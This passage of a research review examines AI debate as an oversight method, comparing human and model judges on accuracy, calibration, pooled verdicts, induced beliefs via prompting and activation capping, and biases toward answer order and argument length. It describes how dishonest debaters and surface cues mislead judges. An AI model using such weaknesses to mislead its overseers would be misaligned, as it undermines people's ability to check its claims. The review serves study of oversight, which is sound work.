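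Adding two more groups gives a better estimate of the gain. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people who read a debate alone, before discussing the question with other judges, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among another 105 who did the same. Neither rise is significant after correction. Over all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 of them correcting a wrong answer and 25 abandoning a right one. The benefit of debate is therefore around ten points, much closer to the seven points that Rahman and colleagues found.

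The questions may have made the truth easier to defend. In all ten topics, the true general statement says that something exists, has happened or is under way, and the false one denies it. The honest debater can name an aircraft, a laboratory or a date, which the dishonest debater then has to explain away. Debate might help people less when the false answer has the vivid details. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. At least one, the supposedly true statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, looks disputable.

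### Whether corrections carry over to related questions

In the related-question condition, 89 people read a debate on one specific question and then answered another from the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed the person's general belief, the second answer should improve too.

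Carro and colleagues report that accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4% and conclude that the benefit of debate carries over, but their own test doesn't support this. Because the two percentages come from different questions, they tested whether 58.4% was better than guessing and got p = 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests. Without the correction, p would be about 0.14, which is still not significant. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one.

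Their other argument is that people did about as well on a related question (58.4%) as on the one debated (57.6%). But the groups were small, and the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the true effects could be quite different. Also, no one measured how people would have answered the related question without reading a debate.

If corrections do carry over to related questions here, it may simply be because each debate was largely about whether the thing exists at all. Anyone who learns that Concorde carried passengers can rule out most of the false statements about supersonic flight. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested this way, showed no overall gain on related questions, moving from 51.8% to 51.0% with true and false beliefs in its instructions.

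### Models with and without an induced belief

Without instructions about beliefs, the eight model judges were already between 68% and 93% accurate before debate, so Carro and colleagues had to induce a false belief to get judges who started with one. The simplest method was to state the general belief in the model's instructions and tell it to respond "authentically from this perspective". The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after debate.

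| Model judge | No induced belief | True belief in the instructions | False belief in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
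| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Of these changes with no induced belief, only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the fall for Gemma (p < .01) are statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is just short of significance (p = .068). Claude fell further in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). The three small open-weight models at the bottom of the table tended to favour whichever argument came first, and most of their losses came from debates where the correct argument came second.

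Starting accuracy explains part of the contrast with people. The 324 people who answered the same question twice abandoned 16% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. With those rates, the equation at the start of this section predicts that a judge who begins at 85% accuracy will end at 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 did about that well, and the other four proprietary models did considerably better. All three open-weight models did worse than the equation predicts from their starting points. The comparison is rough, since people who knew 85% of the answers would presumably hold on to them more firmly. But it means Claude's decline is not good evidence that it weighed the arguments worse than people did.

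The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Before the debate, the researchers asked the model which statement was correct. Afterwards, they told it to judge only by its earlier belief and the arguments, and not to rely on general knowledge. The paper gives no separate version of this instruction for judges without an induced belief. If those judges received it too, it may have led some of them to ignore facts they would otherwise have used.

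Induced beliefs strongly affected the judges' first answers. Whether debate then corrected a false belief depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their mistakes, and their accuracy, averaged over true and false beliefs, rose significantly, to 60.1% and 60.9%. Gemini 3 Flash's results hardly changed. GPT-5.2, which improved most without an induced belief, became less accurate when it had a false one.

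GPT-5.2 could clearly follow the debates, so its decline probably has more to do with the instructions. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners have never worked, and is not allowed to use general knowledge, has good reason to reject a story about banning them. Carro and colleagues also told judges that they could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may see a conflict between revising a belief and staying in character, so its verdict may reflect how it resolved that conflict rather than how convincing it found the evidence.

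Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. When its instructions gave it a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, and when they gave it a false one, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. It seems to have moved towards whatever the consultant was defending. In debate, where it saw arguments for both sides, it moved slightly closer to its assigned belief, but these shifts were small enough to be chance.

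### Other ways to give a model a belief

Carro and colleagues tried two further methods on the open-weight models. In persona prompting, they added demographic details such as religion, gender and political affiliation to the stated belief. In persona capping, they changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. First they had the model answer questions as various characters, such as an astronomer or a person afraid of flying, and compared its average activations with those of its ordinary answers. The difference gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ for that character. While the model judged, they adjusted its activations $\mathbf{h}$ in eight layers:

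$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how far the activations already point in the character's direction. The adjustment raises this value to the threshold $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the model can't drift too far out of character.

To test each method, the team measured how often the model's first answer to a specific question fit the general belief it was supposed to have. With capping alone, the answer fit 58% of the time, not much better than chance. With the methods that stated the belief in words, it fit 76% to 79% of the time, and the differences among those methods were not significant. The next table gives accuracy before and after debate, averaged over judges with true and false beliefs.

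| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping alone | 68% → 63% | 65% → 56% | 42% → 32% |
| Stated belief | 53% → 51% | 63% → 44% | 44% → 40% |
| Stated belief and capping | 51% → 54% | 59% → 40% | 33% → 24% |
| Stated belief and persona | 53% → 48% | 59% → 39% | 47% → 38% |
| All three | 52% → 50% | 57% → 38% | 33% → 24% |

Debate didn't significantly improve any of these models' accuracy under any method. It significantly reduced accuracy only for Qwen, in the four rows with a stated belief. Under the full combination, Qwen with a false belief was right 31% of the time before the debate and 4% after it, and it never switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

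Capping also made Gemma less accurate when the researchers used it alone to give the model a true belief. Before the debate, Gemma was right 62% of the time, compared with 72% when they left it untouched. In this case, capping seems to have disrupted knowledge that the model already had.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about models

The studies disagree less when final accuracy is separated from the gain over the debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, the proprietary models that judged without an induced belief finished at 79% accuracy or higher, far above the human 58%. Rahman and colleagues also found models at least as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues' models had most of their accuracy before the debate began. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 comparison can't confirm or contradict this pattern because it has no starting figures for its models.

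The studies conflict over whether models judge better after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found a clear lead for debate with every model judge. Carro and colleagues tried consultancy with only one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Debate led by two or three points in their study, both with and without an induced belief, but neither difference was significant.

Access to sources is a likely reason for the difference. The COVID-19 debaters could cite articles that the judge couldn't read, so an opponent could bring up evidence that a consultant would have left out. The hidden-story debates were similar, and models did better with debate there too. In contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 had no articles, and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues similarly conclude from the hidden-story experiments that debate may help more when it supplies information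 the judge lacks than when it has to change a belief.

The debaters also differed. Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than GPT-4o and probably argues better for both true and false answers. It is unclear how much this matters because nobody has had both models debate the same questions before the same judges.

The induced beliefs also differed in kind. A COVID-19 persona contains 13 opinions, some of which are right even for a sceptic, and few of which determine whether a particular claim is true. Before reading any arguments, the human sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges. Carro and colleagues gave their models one general statement that made the answer to each specific question fairly obvious. Claude Sonnet 4's initial accuracy was 91% with the true statement and 13% with the false one. An equal mix of the two gives an average of about 52%, so these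 judges' near-human average accuracy is little evidence that they resemble people.

In the human experiments, people's first answers to the specific question fit their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in their instructions. The people who said that supersonic aircraft had never worked presumably didn't know about Concorde, so the debate gave them new information. A model instructed to hold the same belief was almost certainly trained on text about Concorde, and its task is to act as if it wasn't.

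Some models' failure to give up a false belief is weak evidence about how people with that belief would respond. Questions about events after a model's training would make a fairer test, because the model would lack the facts, as most people do, and researchers wouldn't need to tell it what to believe.

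## How confident each kind of judge is, and what pooling several judges adds

A right answer counts the same toward a judge's accuracy whether the judge was 51% or 95% confident. The difference matters for oversight, because overseers can send low-confidence verdicts to a second judge or keep them out of the training data. This only works if judges are calibrated, meaning they are right about as often as their confidence implies. Confidence also affects how well a group of judges can do, since a pooled verdict can give more weight to the more confident members.

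### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $p_i$ is the probability the judge gives to the answer it picks, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

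Expected calibration error looks only at the match between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence.

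Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 debates and get 80 right. Ana reports 80% confidence in every verdict, so her calibration error is zero and her Brier score is 0.16. Ben is just as accurate but reports 95% confidence every time, so his calibration error is 0.15 and his Brier score is 0.183.

Ana's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which 20 verdicts are wrong. It would be more useful if she said 95% on 60 debates and got 57 of them right, then said 57.5% on the other 40 and got 23 right. Her calibration error would still be zero, but her Brier score would drop to 0.126. Keeping only her confident verdicts would leave 60, of which 95% would be right. Researchers call that 95% the selective accuracy, and the share of verdicts kept, here 60%, the coverage.

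### People and GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcripts

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts that people had judged, to compare how confident the model and the people were. People were underconfident in both versions of debate. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in all four formats, especially in consultancy.

In static debate, human judges were right 88% of the time overall. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. This implies that about 77% of the verdicts they gave with less than 75% confidence were also right.

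GPT-4-Turbo, like the human judges, was more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every confidence cut-off. But its accuracy stayed fairly low even among its most confident verdicts, particularly in consultancy. Khan and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the values, so they can't be compared exactly with the human 94%. Still, filtering by confidence clearly works well for these human judges but much less well for this model.

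The two sets of confidence figures come from different instruments, however. People chose a percentage. GPT-4-Turbo never stated one, and the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Khan and colleagues told the model to answer with only the letter A or B, took the log probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ of the two letters, and converted them:

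$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

These values can be extreme. When the team used the same prompt to rate draft arguments, the letter A had a log probability of −0.00015 for one draft, a probability of 99.98%.

Human judges could report at most 95% confidence. Since they were 88% accurate in debate, their average confidence could exceed their accuracy by at most seven points. The model judge had no such limit, and its confidence sometimes stayed above 98% even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict. It also had to answer without reasoning first. Khan and colleagues thought the base version of GPT-4, which hadn't been trained as a chat assistant, would have given better-calibrated probabilities, but they couldn't use it because it always picked A.

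The difference between underconfident people and an overconfident model may therefore come partly from how the team measured confidence. Asking the model to state a percentage on the same scale people used would show how much.

GPT-4-Turbo's calibration improved in interactive debate, where the transcripts included a human judge's questions and comments. The team suspects these messages helped the model. A judge's remarks often reveal which way they are leaning, so the model's confidence in this format wasn't independent of the human judge's.

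### Overconfident people in other experiments

People were not underconfident everywhere. Michael and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error of their human judges' final verdicts, using bins ten percentage points wide. The table gives this error and the judges' average score after deducting 0.05 for each extra round.

| Who argued | Protocol | Expected calibration error | Average score |
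|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Above 90% confidence, judges were overconfident in all four settings. Even in human debate, verdicts given at 95% confidence or more were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

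A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1, so in three of the four settings the average judge would have scored better by not hearing any arguments. These judges were right 74% to 80% of the time, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores sharply, since a wrong answer given at 99% scores −6.6. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would score −0.83 before any deduction for rounds. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24. These consultancies lasted four rounds on average, which accounts for at most 0.2 of the difference, so at least half of it comes from misplaced confidence.

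The difference between expected calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.17 is less certain than it looks, because the measure includes chance variation as miscalibration. In a bin of 15 verdicts from a judge whose true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy will be off by about eight points on average. Chance inflates the figure for human consultancy more than the one for human debate, because consultancy had 96 sessions and debate had 154.

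Rahman and colleagues found people overconfident after both debate and consultancy on COVID-19 claims, most of all when their confidence was above 80%. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, and the consultancy score is worse than judges would get by saying 50% every time. Differences in accuracy explain only part of the gap between the two scores. Judges who always stated their group's true accuracy would have scored 0.21 after debate and 0.24 after consultancy, a gap of 0.03 rather than the actual 0.10.

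Consultancy also raised judges' confidence in wrong answers more than debate did. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy gained 20 points of confidence on average, while those who were wrong both before and after a debate gained 10.

Carro and colleagues saw the same thing with obscure technologies. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68, but accuracy also rose.

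People who were more confident after a debate were still somewhat more likely to be right. In a pool of about 220 people, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among those whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left about 60 people. If the scale is read as a probability, those people were overconfident by at least ten points. A cut-off of 75 gave 94% accuracy in the hidden-story debates, so a threshold that works in one experiment may not work in another.

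### Why people were underconfident in one study

Neither feedback nor incentives can easily explain the difference. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session and ranked them by a score that rewards honest probabilities. Their judges were still overconfident at the top of the scale. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training.

The 95% limit probably matters more. Michael and colleagues' judges could go above 95%, and Rahman and colleagues' scale ran from 0 to 100. Khan and colleagues' judges also made fewer mistakes, which left less room for overconfidence. Human accuracy was 88% in their debates and 70% in the COVID-19 debates, so an average confidence of 85% would have been slightly too low in the first and much too high in the second.

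Judges in the New York University experiments also decided when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges always had three rounds. A judge who stops as soon as they feel sure records a verdict when their confidence is high, whether or not the other side has an answer. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other.

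The wording of the scale may add to the apparent errors in the other two studies. Rahman and colleagues class initial confidence from 0 to 40 as low, but with only two answers, nobody should pick one they think is less than 50% likely. Some people evidently used the scale to express how strongly they felt, and treating those numbers as probabilities makes the Brier score look worse. This can't account for overconfidence above 80%, though. Prior opinions may explain some of that, since people judging claims about masks and vaccines had reasons for confidence unrelated to the debate.

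### Confidence in newer model judges

GPT-4-Turbo's overconfidence may not carry over to later models. Carro and colleagues asked their model judges to state their confidence from 0 to 100, as people did. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outvoted after the debate had an average confidence of 81.5 when they were right and 78.7 when they were wrong. A gap of three points would be almost useless for deciding which verdicts to keep.

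However, these judges had induced beliefs and may have stated a character's confidence, so the result is weak evidence about how well Claude Sonnet 4's own confidence matches its accuracy.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested newer models as judges. They asked the same model to judge the same case several times, with enough randomness in its output for its verdict to vary, but they didn't measure calibration. One of their test sets, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of responses chosen to mislead the judge about which is better.

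The correlations that Yang and colleagues report imply that two verdicts by the same Alibaba Qwen3 model on the same LLMBar pair would differ in only 1% to 3% of cases. Yet the smallest model was right on 46% of the pairs and the largest on 68%. If agreement among repeated verdicts is taken as a measure of confidence, these judges were nearly certain and often wrong. LLMBar contains no debates, and the models' verdicts might vary more after they read two opposing cases.

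### What a majority vote can add

Repeated verdicts that almost never differ are also a problem for pooling. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$. Three judges who are each 70% accurate become 78.4% accurate as a group.

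Judges who share mistakes gain less. Yang and colleagues model this by letting the chance of a correct verdict vary from one question to the next, following a beta distribution with mean $p$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much it varies. At $\rho = 0$, every question is equally hard and the votes are independent. At $\rho = 1$, the judges are either all right or all wrong on any given question. For three judges, the model gives

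$$\text{gain} = p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of three judges who are each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes almost half of the gain. When judges are wrong more often than right, the factor $2p-1$ is negative and so is the gain, because the majority is then wrong more often than a single judge.

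On LLMBar, repeated votes by a Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Yang and colleagues compared the observed accuracy of these juries with the accuracy predicted if judges voted independently. The prediction was typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of response pairs. Once they allowed for correlation between judges, the typical error fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points, so shared mistakes explain nearly all of the juries' shortfall from the first prediction.

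### Several people, or one model several times

Khan and colleagues had four to eight human verdicts on each question in each format, so they could later calculate how accurate groups of different sizes would have been. They tried taking a simple majority, using the most confident judge's verdict, and weighting votes by confidence. Every method raised accuracy in every format. Weighting by confidence worked best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

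Three independent judges who are each 88% accurate would reach 96% by majority vote, and five would reach almost 99%. The human groups came close to these figures, so the judges' mistakes seem to have overlapped very little. There were only 47 questions, though, so each one changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

Each verdict takes nine minutes or more, so pooling six people's verdicts takes at least 54 minutes of their combined time per question. Filtering by confidence needs only one person and reached 94% accuracy in static debate, but it leaves a third of the questions unanswered.

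The same team had GPT-4-Turbo judge repeatedly and took the majority verdict. In debate, this raised accuracy by about four percentage points and removed 19% of the errors, with no further improvement beyond three votes. In consultancy, it lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

The human judges of one question were different people, and each had read a newly generated transcript. Pooling their verdicts therefore also averaged out debaters' unlucky choices of quotations, which were the most common cause of wrong human verdicts. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the benefit came mainly from variation among judges or among debates, so it can't be assumed that people's errors are simply more independent than the model's. Repeating one model's verdict on a single transcript can't correct for a debater's failure to quote the best passage. Giving the model several different debates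 on the same question would match the human groups more closely.

Something similar may explain why pooling helped people in consultancy. The program picked each consultant's answer at random, so a group's verdicts on one question usually came from some people who had heard the case for A and some who had heard the case for B. Together they had heard both sides, as a single judge does in debate.

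When a single model votes repeatedly on one consultancy, it sees only one side's argument each time. Suppose it is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 18% with dishonest ones, for an average of 54%. Taking the majority of three independent votes would raise the first figure to 97% and lower the second to 9%, and the average would drop to 53%. Majority voting makes the model's judgments more consistent, including its main mistake here, which is believing dishonest consultants.

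### Human groups and model panels with prior beliefs

In their analysis, Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read debates on the same question, though the members never met. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it with votes weighted by confidence (p = .028), and from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority (also p = .028).

These 19-point rises combine the effects of debate and pooling. Individual members gained 13 points during the debate, since 19.9% corrected a wrong answer and 6.9% abandoned a right one. Single verdicts in a largely overlapping pool were right 61% of the time after debate, so pooling itself added between one and four points. Three independent judges who were each right 61% of the time would gain about five points from pooling. The advantage of weighting over a simple majority is even less certain, because weighting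 produced 47 correct groups and a simple majority produced 45.

Members' prior beliefs still affected how accurate groups were after the debate. With weighted votes, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief. When most had started with the false one, groups were right 44% of the time, up from 19%.

Discussion didn't improve people's accuracy further. In a separate condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants discussed the question with two language models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be chance. People in both conditions ended up much more confident than they had been before the debate.

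The accuracy of the model panels did not improve significantly from the start of the debate to the end under any voting method. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple majority and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes. Seven copies finished at 56.3% and 62.1%, respectively, but neither result was significantly higher than the one for three copies.

The design left these panels little chance of doing better. Carro and colleagues split each panel as evenly as possible between judges with true and false induced beliefs, so judges with true beliefs had a majority of one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. If every judge votes according to its assigned belief, a simple majority is right half the time, whatever the panel's size. A fairer comparison with people would use models without an assigned belief. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4 was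 right 79% of the time after debate, but the researchers didn't test panels of such judges.

After the debate, the judges on each panel exchanged arguments for three rounds. In panels of three Claude judges, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges switched, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer somewhat more often than outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs.

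In seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), and outvoted judges who were wrong switched more often than outvoted judges who were right. The same panels had been 61.3% accurate before the debate, so part of this gain recovered accuracy they had since lost. These judges also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

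Yang and colleagues tested votes by juries of different models, but on pairs of responses rather than debates. These juries were also less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent, so judges from different developers still shared some mistakes.

Pairs of judges also discussed LLMBar cases. The score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose by 24 points to 89.7% when it discussed them with the much stronger GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone, so the pair did no better than its stronger member. The 24-point gain is also doubtful, because the program counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for A and didn't record how often that happened.

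## Which features of an argument sway people and which sway models

Judges make the same mistakes when the same misleading feature of an argument sways all of them. Some features bear on which answer is true. In the freighter debate, the log page that names the planet is evidence no matter who quotes it or where it appears in the transcript. Other features, such as an argument's length, position or formatting, are surface cues that can sway a judge without bearing on the answer.

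Researchers test whether a judge responds to a surface cue by changing only the cue and keeping the content fixed. They can show the same two arguments in the opposite order, or format the same text as a list. If the verdict then changes, the content can't be the reason. Length is harder to isolate because a longer argument usually contains more evidence. Studies that only record which arguments succeeded can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of evidence.

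### The order of the answers

When Khan and colleagues swapped the answers between positions A and B, the accuracy of their model judges could change sharply, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaging over both orders keeps this from inflating the score, but it doesn't cure the judge. If the verdict depends on position in a share $f$ of the debates, the judge gets one of the two readings right in each of them, so its overall accuracy is

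$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,c + \frac{f}{2}$$

where $c$ is its accuracy on the remaining debates. With $f$ at 30% and $c$ at 90%, the judge scores 78%. If the correct answer had always been in the position it favours, it would have scored 93%.

The team expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever the swap reversed its verdict. Its average confidence did fall in these cases, but in 25% of them it stayed above 98% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts. (The wording could also mean 25% of all cases, which seems too high for a judge that was right in three quarters of the debates.)

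Khan and colleagues call people's position bias minimal in a caption, in contrast to the models' bias, but write in the text that people and GPT-4-Turbo have a similar position bias. They report in both places that people's bias was larger when they had only the question and the answers, which makes sense if people lean towards one position when they guess.

The human measurement is also less precise. People judged each debate only once, so the team randomised the position and compared different verdicts. If the 953 judgements in the main test were split evenly over the four formats and two positions, each group had about 120. Chance alone could then produce an eight-point difference between positions, so the team could have missed a modest human bias.

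Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of argument order on newer models. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and named the party that should win. The format resembles a single-round debate, except that no verdict counts as correct.

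Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in every trial in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1. This changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows six of the 20 set-ups.

| Judge | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Chose the party listed first | Two runs without arguments would differ in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
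| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 26% | 41% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 40% |

Only eight of the 20 set-ups showed a significant preference for one position. GPT-5 nano chose each position about equally often, yet its verdict changed more often than if it had been decided by coin toss. A test for position preference alone would have missed this instability.

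The last column shows how much of the change could be due to randomness. Suttle and Lillis report how often each model gave its most common verdict on a case when it read no arguments. If that share is $s$, two independent runs differ at most $2s(1-s)$ of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $s$ is 92%, so up to 15% of verdicts could change without any reordering, and the observed 11% is not evidence that order affects its verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 18% is well above what randomness would produce. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters beyond randomness for almost all their judges, but they compare the changes with $1-s$, which understates how often two runs differ. Rerunning the same prompts in the original order would have been a better control.

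### Quotations and the labels on them

The label that marks a quotation as unverified is evidence rather than a surface cue, because it means the quoted words may not be in the story. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them. The team revised the judges' prompt to reduce this, but doesn't report how often it happened.

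People seem to have taken the label seriously, and it sometimes misled them. Unverified quotations from a consultant defending the right answer contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, or about three cases. This never happened in debate. The human judges had few chances to fall for invented quotations, though, because the GPT-4-Turbo debaters mostly quoted accurately. Weaker debaters invented more quotations, but people judged far fewer of their debates.

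The team also tested how much of the judge's accuracy came from the quotations and how much from the argument around them. GPT-4-Turbo argued with quotations alone, with argument alone, or with both, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo judged. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with argument alone, because the side with the wrong answer could make up a story. It was most accurate with quotations alone, far more so than with quotations and argument together. The results appear only in a chart, without printed values.

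The debaters' own words made this judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues explain that any free text helps the side with the wrong answer, which can use it to misrepresent genuine quotations. They kept the written arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read.

They never ran the test with people. In their survey, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations, but people don't always know what sways them. Quotations alone might also help people less than they helped GPT-4-Turbo. In the debate about the two aliens in Tangier, for example, the human judge saw two genuine speeches and needed someone to explain who was speaking.

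### Longer arguments

Length first became a confound when Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters. In one method, a second model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether they were better.

To check, they ran a tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each played three debaters, one told to write 100 words per argument, one 200 and one 300. The debaters' Elo ratings rose clearly with the word limit, and the team concluded that the judge favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. This was one reason they set word limits in the main comparison.

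The tournament didn't hold the content fixed, however. A debater with 300 words can include more quotations and answer more of the opponent's points, and both are good reasons for a judge to prefer that debater. A cleaner test would pad a 100-word argument to 300 words without adding content. Whatever its cause, the rise in ratings is a good reason to cap length, because otherwise the debater who writes more has an advantage.

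The team tested human judges on short arguments of 80 to 110 words and long ones of 300 to 350, using 32 questions and collecting 578 judgements. It reports the results only in a chart, but human accuracy in static debate varied by just six points across all its experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so tripling the length made little difference to accuracy.

People may still be swayed by length. In the human trial, both debaters wrote short arguments or both wrote long ones, so neither could gain an advantage by writing more. That trial measured whether length affects judges' accuracy. In the model tournament, debaters with different length limits could meet, so it measured whether length wins debates. Nobody had people choose between a short argument and a long one. In the survey, nine of the 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference.

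Newer models don't all reward quantity. Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the separate points in each legal argument. The side that made more points won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged with thinking enabled, but only 43% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro judged with the smaller thinking budget. The count had a significant effect in eight of the 20 set-ups, five of which favoured more points and three fewer. This is only indirect evidence about length, because points aren't the same as words and an advocate with a strong case may need fewer points. But it doesn't support the assumption that every model judge has the bias GPT-4-Turbo had in 2023.

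### Replies that changed someone's mind

Better evidence that length correlates with persuasion in people comes from outside debate. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The team assembled 3,016 pairs, each matching a reply that had earned a delta with an unsuccessful reply to the same post.

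Eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, read each reply separately. The researchers told the model to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view. They measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, $p_e$ is 0.5 however many replies the model accepts, and kappa is $2p_o - 1$. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models agreed with the posters on 54% to 59% of the replies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

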